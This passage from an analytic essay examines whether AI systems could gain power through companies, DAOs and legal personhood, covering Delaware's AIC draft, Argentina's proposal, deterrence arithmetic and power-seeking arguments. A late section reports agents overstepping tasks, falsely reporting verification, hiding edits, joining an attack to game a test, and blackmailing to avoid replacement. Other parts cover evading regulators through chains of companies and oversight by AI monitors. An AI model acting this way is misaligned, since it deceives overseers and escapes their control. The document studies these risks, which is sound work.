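If this worked, the company would be a legal person that could own its assets, make contracts and sue. No shareholder could take the profits or replace the software. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes the arrangement as a possible loophole that needs neither a new law nor a favourable court ruling.

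Step 4 is the weak point. Under the model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Two companies could also own each other, so that each always has a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that courts should not read the statutes this way. No court is known to have settled the question for a company run by AI.

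In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's basic argument but worried about its consequences. He expected companies controlled by software to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is especially useful. He also doubted that governments would stop them, because states and countries compete for registration fees and a company can move to whichever has the most convenient rules.

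Daniel Gervais and John Nay took up the idea more hopefully in a 2023 essay in *Science*, which claimed that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company. Nay, who now heads the legal AI company Norm Ai, repeats the claim in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). But a lack of clear prohibition is weaker than permission. A memberless company would also need a bank account, and banks usually have to identify a human who controls the company before opening one.

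### Organisations and wallets on a blockchain

An AI agent can avoid banks by using a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together. Spending cryptocurrency from a wallet requires only its private key, a long secret number, and the ledger does not record whether the holder is human. A program stored on the ledger, called a smart contract, can also hold assets at its own address and pay them out according to its code.

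A cryptocurrency wallet is the easiest way for an AI agent to control assets. The agent could pay for computing power or hire people who accept cryptocurrency. But it would not have legal title to the coins and could not sue a thief who copied its key. The person who runs its server might also be able to copy the key, and companies that issue cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar can freeze the coins in a wallet. To buy a house or a factory, the agent would still need a legal person to sign.

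Regulators could make such a wallet harder to use in the ordinary economy. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes identity checks that follow the chain of control behind each company or machine. If the chain doesn't lead to an accountable human, the system would treat the entity as dormant. These checks would do little to prevent payments between two wallets, but they could stop an agent from turning its coins into bank deposits or land.

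The members of a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) hold digital tokens, which are something like shares, and vote on what to do. Smart contracts carry out some or all of their decisions. The Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022) allows a DAO to register as a limited liability company, which is a legal person. An AI agent that bought most of the tokens through a wallet could then direct the company, although no register would name the agent as its owner.

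Organisations that do not register take a considerable risk. In 2023 an American court held that Ooki DAO, an unregistered trading organisation, was a person that the financial regulator could sue. It imposed a penalty of about $644,000 and ordered the DAO to take down its website. In a case about the DAO's predecessor, bZx, another judge let customers pursue a claim that token holders were partners and personally liable for its debts. Human members would therefore have good reason to leave such an organisation once an AI agent took it over.

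### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is considering a legal route with fewer uncertainties. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In July 2025 the governor signed *HJR 7* (Delaware General Assembly, 2025), which directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a *regulatory sandbox* for AI agents. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which participants can get exemptions from some rules.

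The result was the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June 2026. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business, and would have to keep a signed record of everything it does. The AIC could own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name, but it could not do banking.

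Each AIC must have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware company, though only companies and other organisations can apply for the trial. The member receives the profits and can replace or retrain the agent, or dissolve the AIC, at any time. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, so Bayern's route is not available.

The agent would therefore have less independence than some accounts suggest. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, writes that the company could sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights. In the terms of premise 5, the agent could lawfully use the company's assets within its stated purpose, as long as the member and the state allowed it.

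A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would approve each applicant. A test could last up to 24 months. Before doing business with anyone, the AIC would have to tell them that it was part of a temporary experiment that Delaware did not endorse. The applicant would have to swear that it can terminate the agent. If the official in charge had reasonable grounds to think a participant was breaking the law or harming the state's residents, the official could order the AIC dissolved immediately. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

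The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but it does not clearly prevent an AIC from owning an ordinary Delaware company that is the member of a second AIC. During the trial, the committee could refuse such an application. If Delaware later made AICs permanent and approval automatic, AI agents could build long chains of companies with a human only at the far end.

Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, defended the plan in a commentary for Fortune (2026), arguing that a legal identity would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Stan points out a conflict of interest, since one of them would run the programme and the other runs a company that would build for it. Quinn also objects that many of the records participants submit would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The public might therefore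 learn little from an experiment meant to produce evidence.

According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of 19 November 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that it has cleared a legislative subcommittee. That was probably part of preparing the draft, because a bill's formal passage starts only once it is introduced. Legislators will probably take it up in 2027.

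### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's plan sounds more radical. On 4 June 2026, in the *Financial Times*, President Milei announced laws for "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents and robots. Accounts of what his government filed differ:

- Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports that a new companies bill, sent to Congress in late May, provides for "automated companies" that need no human employees, and also for DAOs.
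- Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, describes a new category called the non-human corporation, which can hold assets and sign contracts with or without human shareholders.
- El Cronista reports the ministry's promise of a chapter on AI companies in a bill it had yet to send. It adds that existing Argentine law does not recognise a company without people behind it.

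The bill also requires more human involvement than Milei's phrase implies. Stanciuc reports that even the most autonomous format, which resembles a DAO, needs a human legal representative to sign whatever requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations during its formation. The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company has properly registered, so creditors get less protection than this requirement suggests.

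Article 260 of the bill goes further and requires the administrators of these organisations to be human. A company using the DAO format would therefore have human decision-makers on paper, though they might approve whatever the software proposed. The position of "automated companies" is less clear. Another companies bill before Argentina's Chamber of Deputies calls for identifiable humans to be responsible.

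Milei has not given up the idea. According to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026), he promised AI companies limited liability when he spoke at the United Nations and to business audiences in New York in September 2026. Markovic, in an account from December, still describes the non-human corporation as a proposal.

### What the state bans leave open

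Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four such states. Public opinion supports the bans. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of American voters wanted the law always to treat AI as a tool, and 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

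These bans would probably stop a court from recognising an AI system as the owner of a house. Markovic explains that they restrict AI-run companies much less, because such a company is an ordinary legal person that uses software to make its decisions. American states also generally recognise companies formed in other states, so a Delaware AIC might well be able to trade in Idaho.

In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that an AI running an American company would inherit the many rights of people that such companies have accumulated, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. Legally, the rights would still belong to the company, and under Delaware's draft a human or corporate member could stop the spending. But if the member did not intervene, an AI agent could finance a political campaign even in a state that bans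 AI personhood.

California has instead passed a law on liability. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the defence Air Canada tried. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it, so the law does not fully answer Hadfield's worry about unpredictable agents.

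AB 316 also works only if there is a defendant who can pay. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) argues that OpenAI is easy to find and sue when its agents break into another company's computers, but that suing the owner is not possible when nobody owns the agent. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, wants a credit system for AI agents to fill this gap.

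### Harari and Milei on punishment

Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June 2026, arguing that legal personhood would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems. A legal person can open an account, lend, lobby and sue, so a state that grants the status grants all these powers at once. He warned that a country might become "not a company-state, but an AI-state", with non-human corporations governing its inhabitants.

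His main objection was that AI systems, unlike human executives, cannot be sent to prison for breaking the law. An AI-run company might therefore take risks and exploit loopholes that would frighten a human board. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that AI systems have no bodies to confine and no human feelings that a punishment could work on.

Milei replied later that month, and the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* sets out his arguments. He noted that Harari had praised limited liability in *Sapiens* as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions. He wrote that nobody can imprison a corporation either, yet legal systems punish corporations all the time with fines, confiscation and dissolution. He argued that these threats should also deter an AI agent if it values its survival or its resources. He also argued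 that autonomous AI organisations may appear whatever the law says, and that governments will find them easier to monitor and punish if they are legal persons.

Milei is right that a punishment does not have to hurt. An agent that wants to sell as many shoes as possible has a reason to avoid a fine, because it needs the money to buy inventory. But ordinary corporations are weak evidence that fines are enough. The people who run them can go to prison, so corporate behaviour does not show how companies would act if fines were the only threat.

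Dissolving an AI-run corporation has a similar weakness, because it does not delete the software that ran the company, and the same agent might be running a new one the next day. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run corporations leave humans in charge because a state can dissolve any corporation it has created, but that power extends only to the company. Delaware's draft deals with this by requiring applicants to be able to terminate the agent itself.

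Milei also drew on Isaac Asimov's robot stories to suggest that advanced AI systems might be very cautious because they could calculate consequences so precisely. But this precision wouldn't necessarily make them cautious, since an agent that calculates well would break a rule whenever it expected to benefit.

### When breaking a rule pays

A simple formula shows when it is a good bet. Let *G* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, *F* the fine and *A* the company's assets. A court cannot collect more than the company has, so it collects whichever is smaller, *F* or *A*. If the company cares only about its average profit, breaking the rule pays when

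*G* > *p* × min(*F*, *A*).

Suppose breaking a law would earn a company $1 million, the fine is $10 million and the chance of punishment is 20 percent. If the company has enough assets to pay the fine, its expected loss is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million. That is twice the gain, so the fine deters the company.

If the company has only $0.5 million, it can expect to lose 0.2 × $0.5 million, or $100,000, so breaking the rule gains it $900,000 on average. A larger fine would not help deter the company, because it could not pay the original one. Even certain punishment would not be enough, since the company would lose $0.5 million and gain $1 million. With a 20 percent chance of punishment, the company needs at least $5 million in assets for the threat of a fine to deter it.

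Confiscating the gain helps if the company still has the money. A court that took both the $0.5 million and the $1 million gain would deter the company if the chance of punishment exceeded two-thirds. At a 20 percent chance, the expected loss is only $300,000.

Milei's case for dissolution is strongest for an established business. If *V* is what the company would earn by staying in business, dissolution raises the expected loss to *p* × (min(*F*, *A*) + *V*). Suppose the poorer company has loyal customers and a licence, together worth $6 million in future profits. It can expect to lose 0.2 × $6.5 million, or $1.3 million, so it will obey. But for an agent that can start again under another name, *V* may be little more than the registration fee.

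Prison adds a penalty that does not depend on how much the company owns. If a human manager would dread prison as much as losing $20 million, a 5 percent chance of it adds the equivalent of $1 million to the $100,000 the poorer company can expect to lose. That is enough to deter a manager who would receive the whole gain. This supports Harari, but only for companies with too few assets for fines to deter them. Fines can still deter a rich AI-run company that is trying to stay in business.

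### Dividing one business into many companies

The formula gives owners a reason to keep little money in each company. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper on this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose an owner puts $5 million in a single company. If that company breaks a rule, all $5 million is at risk. If the owner instead divides the money equally among ten companies and lets one of them break the rule, only $500,000 is at risk, and the expected loss falls from $1 million to $100,000. Zucca concludes that capital requirements lose their effect when they apply to each entity separately.

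Human owners already use subsidiaries in this way, but each subsidiary usually needs directors, accounts and staff. An AI agent could do that work for hundreds of companies. Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for control of advanced AI, describes a version in which a large firm creates an AI entity to take decisions too risky for the firm itself, then lets the entity fail.

The second problem Zucca raises is that many of these entities may run on the same model. Suppose a thousand companies each hold $0.5 million, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of causing $2 million of harm. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year, causing $20 million of harm. A common insurance fund could cover that by charging each company $20,000 a year. If the companies all share one defect, nothing happens in most years, then all thousand fail at once.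 They cause $2 billion of harm but hold only $500 million between them, so the victims bear most of the loss.

In that case the developer of the model is in the best position to prevent the harm, but Zucca finds that current liability rules make developers pay only a small fraction of what their defects cost. He compares the developer to a bank that made mortgage loans and sold them to investors, and the victims to investors who hold a claim they never chose and cannot price. Rules on such sales now make the seller keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca thinks a developer would need to bear nearly all the losses that the companies using its model could not pay.

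Ordinary solvency rules would not solve this. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a standard of 99.5 percent. If a shared defect causes a disaster once in 300 years, a company can meet the standard without holding any capital against the disaster, so it saves nothing by preventing it.

Zucca proposes that the law add up liability across all entities under common control, so that the ten companies in the example would again count as one with $5 million. He would make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. He wants regulators to judge capital rules by the behaviour they encourage as well as by whether companies stay solvent. The first proposal depends on identifying who controls each company, which would be hard if an AI agent controlled them instead of a human.

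Delaware's draft offers a partial solution, but its wording is confusing. The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means, among other things, that its assets exceed its debts by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. If the AIC falls short, its creditors can demand that the member add money. Read literally, this means a $10 million fine on an AIC with $0.5 million would leave the member owing more than $9.5 million. But under another clause, the AIC's debts are its own, and the member does not have to help pay them merely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

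If the duty to add money prevailed, *A* in the formula would include the member's assets, and a rich member would have a strong reason to watch the agent closely. A member that was a company with almost no assets could not pay, though applicants for the trial must show that they have adequate capital of their own.

### Companies that copy themselves

*The Rights Monster*, which Hoel wrote with Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, considers what happens when companies like these act together. They call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. In their main scenario, as Markovic summarises it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator takes action against one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to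 hold them.

A similar trick in computer security is called a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many users. Here, each false identity is a real company with the right to sue. In the formula, moving assets reduces *A* and copying reduces *V*. If an M-corp has a 20 percent chance of punishment and would have only $20,000 left to pay the fine, its expected loss is $4,000.

Courts can freeze assets before a trial and reverse transfers that a debtor made to cheat its creditors. But they have to find the assets and get a foreign court or bank to cooperate, while the group may need only minutes to move them again. Human criminals use shell companies in much the same way, and investigators sometimes catch them by finding someone who will inform on the others. Copies of one AI agent may be less likely to do this.

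Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to have trouble proving intent. In a criminal case against a company, prosecutors often rely on evidence of what its employees knew and wanted. The equivalent for an M-corp might be millions or billions of documents recording an AI's reasoning, possibly in a form that people cannot read. Delaware's draft would presume that an AI agent intended everything it did, along with any consequences that a sensible person could have foreseen. This would make cases against an AIC much easier to prove, but the company might still lack the money to pay a penalty.

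Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require every company to have a named person who has real control of it and answers for its actions. They propose a national register that gives each AI agent a number, like a car's licence plate, that can be traced to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that humans cannot read and place more of the liability on developers who build opaque agents. They also suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could help cut M-corps off from banks.

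As Markovic notes, they are arguing for one side. Others, such as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, think some rights for AI would make humans safer. But the bank proposal looks useful on either view, because every route except the crypto wallet eventually needs an account. It could also work against companies from countries with lax registers, if the countries where they want to do business enforce it.

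Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how far one country can restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The second problem predates AI. A 1998 review for the British government estimated that the roughly 575 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships. Many residents lent their names to businesses that other people ran. A rule that required real control would disqualify such directors, but a prosecutor would have to prove that someone who signs whatever an AI agent sends them never makes their own decisions.

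## Whether the power would belong to the AI or to its owners

Premise 6 is that what AI gains through law and finance will serve ends that no human controls. This is false for any agent whose owner can spend its gains as she likes. But an owner who signs whatever an AI agent sends her has given up control of her company, even though she keeps every legal right to it.

There are three possible outcomes, which roughly match the routes to human disempowerment that Bales lists:

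- **Owner rule.** The people who own or command AI systems decide what the systems' money, legal work and force are for.
- **AI rule.** AI systems use these things for ends of their own, which no human intended.
- **Drift.** Many reasonable decisions to delegate add up to a result that no owner wanted and no AI system was aiming for.

Harari's conclusion, as he wrote it, would be true only under AI rule. Under owner rule, a few humans would have more power than ever and the rest would have less. Under drift, humans would lose power without any computer gaining the ability to achieve its goals.

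### Rulers who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that leaders have always depended on other people's cooperation and that AI could end this dependence. In August 1991, for example, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They had tanks in the streets, but the elite soldiers they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to rely on people who might refuse orders.

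A plot would also be easier to hide. If it needs 10,000 people and each has a 0.1 percent chance of giving it away, the chance that nobody does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With ten people, and machines doing the rest, it is 99 percent. (This treats the people's decisions as independent. Fear can keep thousands quiet at once, as it may have done with Philip IV's officials.)

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to that person, and because AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass to later versions that governments then buy. A small group could also keep to itself AI systems far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

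This argument uses Harari's premise about members but reaches a different conclusion. If a million agents all do what one minister tells them, they are the minister's members, and *n*(*x*) rises for her rather than for any AI system. Other humans lose power, including the soldiers and clerks who used to be able to limit what a minister could do by refusing orders.

The plotters would need a large lead, since courts, opposition parties and foreign governments could have AI systems too. They would also have to trust their own AI systems. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters could not easily use humans to control these systems during the coup, so any with goals of their own would have an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves rather than for their owners.

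AI's owners might also come to rule without a coup. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that people should worry about who controls those who control the AI. Rulers and the rich have always needed other people's labour, and he thinks fear of socialist revolution led the advanced economies to build welfare states. If machines did the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or pensions. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Norway's government has had a huge income from oil for decades and still answers to voters, which suggests that the outcome is avoidable, although Norway was a stable democracy before it found the oil.

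### Why an AI system might want resources

The best-known argument for expecting AI rule doesn't assume that machines are greedy or hostile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out its two main ideas in a paper from 2012, and Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, developed it into a longer case. In outline, it goes like this:

1. An AI system can be very intelligent and have almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.
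2. Companies will build systems that make plans and understand their own situation, because such systems are useful.
3. It is hard to give a system exactly the goals its makers intend, so some systems will have different ones.
4. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with a very wide range of goals. This is the core of Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*.
5. A system that plans well will notice this and try to get these things, sometimes in ways its makers did not intend.
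6. Some systems will succeed on such a scale that humans lose power permanently.

Suppose an agent's goal is to get as many people as possible to visit a museum over the next twenty years. It has no interest in power for its own sake, but a bigger budget would pay for more exhibitions, and it can't bring in more visitors if somebody switches it off. Having more resources and staying switched on would also help an agent whose goal was to sell shoes or prove theorems.

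Carlsmith's example of a simple system that behaved this way comes from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned points only for staying hidden, and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked ramps they had no use for so that the seekers could not climb over their walls.

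Carlsmith treats step 5 as an empirical claim that could be false. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This is harmful, but the system is not trying to gain anything. Training might produce systems that never consider seizing power, since developers will penalise any attempt they see. Carlsmith doubts this would be easy, because the system would have to keep overlooking a method it knows would work. He first estimated the chance of the whole argument coming true by 2070 at about 5 percent, and later raised it to more than 10 percent.

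### Objections from philosophers

Something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much of his time. An AI system whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. Carlsmith partly answers this by pointing out that hardly anyone tries to found a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. So the question is whether a very capable system could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something you don't want, so anyone who assumes there would be few is already assuming something about the system's desires.

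Gallow then asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would probably do. He finds three weak tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to prefer choices that lead to more choices later. He does not find a general tendency to acquire resources. The third tendency is close to Bostrom's idea, though, because money is useful mainly for the choices it makes possible later.

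Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and of chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals will tend to prefer it. Often, however, neither position offers more. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options:

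- It can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 25 percent, which leaves the other nine with about 8 percent each.

Suppose an agent can either rule out one outcome or raise one outcome's chance to 25 percent. If it hates one outcome and likes all the others, it should rule out the one it hates, because that guarantees a good result, while raising the chance of another gives it only a 92 percent chance of a good result. If it likes only one outcome, it should raise that outcome's chance, because ruling out a different one would leave the outcome it likes at only 11 percent. So nobody can predict the choice without knowing the agent's goals.

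The prediction that an AI will seek power is much firmer if the AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with every goal. Tarsney thinks the instrumental argument may have little predictive value in a world of many rivals, where none can hope for that much power. Harari's scenario of millions of AI-run companies starts out as such a world, so the argument is weakest in the early stages, when law and finance would matter most.

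Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals. He denies that this shows AI systems will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice the others to one of them. He writes that money would help him, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

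Thorstad also criticises a 2021 mathematical version of the argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts the final states an agent can reach. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among 99 others. If the agent's preferences are random, its favourite state is one of those 99 in 99 percent of cases, so it will nearly always stay on. Thorstad objects that developers do not pick preferences at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across. The same counting would also imply that an agent prefers a harmless dream world to reality if its designers gave the dream world enough states.

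His objection is strong against deriving AI rule from logic alone, but it leaves open what training produces. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this because language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. However, a refusal in conversation is weaker evidence than how agents behave when they have a task to complete.

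### What agents do beyond their instructions

AI agents often do more than people ask of them, even on harmless tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) covers about 7,500 runs of four coding products on 500 such tasks. In one example, three of the four products deleted an old settings file nobody had told them to touch. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so an agent has to infer it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing the sentence that stated the limits raised the rate of such behaviour in one product, Claude Code, from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. These agents seem to be overdoing their jobs, and a clear instruction largely prevents it.

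*The Agent Knew* (2026) lists several cases in which other agents concealed what they did. A preview version of GPT-5.6 marked an equation as "computed and verified" despite knowing that this was false. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorised edits from the record of changes. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting back to users.

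The most serious case involved the OpenAI agents that shared a secret message board. METR found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how their test was scored. It also found that agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their task, which weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. When OpenAI wiped the message board, the agents built a new one, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

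In tests, four of Anthropic's models reached the open internet without escaping, and some attacked real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, then connected it by mistake.

Researchers have also built situations that tempt a model to disobey. In 2025, Anthropic found that leading models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It has since reported substantial progress on those tests, but a 2026 follow-up describes models that acted against instructions for other reasons, such as protecting another model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

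All this supports the instrumental argument insofar as agents do acquire tools and access that help with a goal, including some that nobody offered them. It is much weaker evidence that agents have lasting ambitions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they planned to use what they gained for anything afterwards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also from 2026, likewise argues that the empirical case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantially more evidence. Better evidence would be an agent that finished its task and then kept money or computing power for a later purpose of its own.

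But an owner could give an AI system a goal with no end date, for example by telling it to make a company grow and then no longer paying attention.

### A manager who understands the accounts

An owner can lose control to an agent even when the agent's aims are modest. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, which arises when a principal hires an agent who knows more about the work than she does and may want something different.

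Suppose a woman owns a chain of bakeries that makes £500,000 in a good year and £300,000 in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. Her manager keeps the accounts, and she sees only his report. In a good year he can report £300,000 and spend the other £200,000 on a grand office and jobs for his friends. If she never checks, this costs her £100,000 a year on average.

She can hire an accountant for £30,000 whenever the manager reports a bad year. If the accountant finds the missing money, the manager has to return it and loses his job, which is worth £300,000 to him. Let *a* be the share of bad reports she checks and *q* the chance that a check uncovers cheating. The manager gains by cheating if

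(1 − *aq*) × £200,000 > *aq* × £300,000, which simplifies to *aq* < 0.4.

If the accountant always finds the truth, the owner needs to check only slightly more than 40 percent of bad reports to deter cheating. Those checks cost her about £6,000 a year if the manager is honest. If the accountant finds the truth half the time, she has to check twice as many. If he finds it only 30 percent of the time, the manager still gains by cheating even when she checks every report. She then still owns the bakeries, but the manager decides what happens to £200,000 of a good year's profit.

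An AI manager could be better or worse for her. It may have no use for an office or friends, and so gain nothing by cheating. But if it wants something else, such as opening more bakeries than she would like, dismissal may not be a penalty for it. Then *aq* would have to be 1, meaning she would have to catch it every time. If the accounts involve financial devices that no human understands, a human accountant's *q* could be close to zero.

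She could use a second AI system as the accountant. This would help a great deal if the two systems were independent, but Claudius and its AI boss ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

### When ownership stops being control

AI companies already face this problem with their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies are handing their research to AI agents, first the work itself, then the checking, and finally the decisions. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People therefore read at most about one in a million of all the records, so human control depends almost entirely on whether the monitors flag the right ones. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1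 percent to 26 percent.

People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But companies are under pressure to hand more decisions to AI, because a company that removes the human gets its results much sooner than a rival that does not. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude spends about 80 percent of its working sessions waiting for a human.

Shareholders have long been in a similar position. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means estimated that managers controlled 44 percent of America's 200 largest non-financial companies, because each had so many small shareholders that none of them could direct it. These shareholders had lost most of their say in what the company did, but they still received dividends, and an outsider could buy up the shares of a badly run company and replace its managers.

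By Weber's definition of power, an owner still controls an agent if she would probably get her way when they disagreed. She can therefore lose control while keeping legal title. To get her way, she has to notice the disagreement, which depends on *q*, and be able to afford to replace the agent. If only this agent understands the company's contracts, and replacing it would cost £2 million in lost business, she will put up with anything it does that costs her less than that.

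### When every agent obeys

Drift can happen even when every agent obeys. Suppose two rival companies can each spend £1 million a year on AI agents that look for reasons to sue the other. If only one does so, it wins £1.5 million from the other, a net gain of £500,000. If both do, their claims cancel out and each is £1 million worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both owners give the order and both lose money, even though their agents carry out their instructions perfectly.

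Two companies could agree to stop, but agreement would be much harder among a million companies whose agents bargain, lobby and sue all day, particularly if the owners no longer follow the details. When this happens slowly across a whole society, researchers call it *gradual disempowerment*. In the example, the £2 million goes to the firms that supply the legal agents, and those firms did not have to plan it either.

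## Whether humans could keep or take back control

Premise 7 is that humans do not, or cannot, take back what AI systems gain. An AI-run company with its own goals, a large fortune and better lawyers than anyone else would still have little power in Weber's sense if an official could quickly shut it down. Harari's own theory strengthens this objection to his conclusion, because if money, companies and laws exist only while enough people treat them as existing, people can end them by no longer doing so.

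### What states can withdraw

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up about 86 percent of the country's cash by value. The announcement changed what the notes counted as, in Searle's terms, without the police having to find any of them. The notes were soon worthless unless their owners could get a bank to accept them.

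Governments can freeze or seize bank balances and company shares more easily than banknotes, because balances and shares are entries in registers that someone keeps. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves by forbidding financial institutions to carry out the bank's orders. Russia could not spend the money despite having a large army and nuclear weapons.

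AI systems also have physical needs that make them hard to hide. The most capable ones run on specialised chips in data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a city. People own these buildings, repair them and supply the power, so a government can order the owner to switch the machines off or have the power cut off. It can also suspend or cancel a company's permit to operate an AI system. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business the following year.

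The Indian case also shows how such a measure can miss the people it targets. The government expected people with large hoards of untaxed cash would not dare to deposit it. But the Reserve Bank of India reported in 2018 that 99.3 percent of the notes had come back. Many hoarders had evidently found other people to deposit the cash for them, much as an AI agent might use nominees. Meanwhile, millions of people who had done nothing wrong queued for weeks to get money for food.

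### The withdrawal of June 2026

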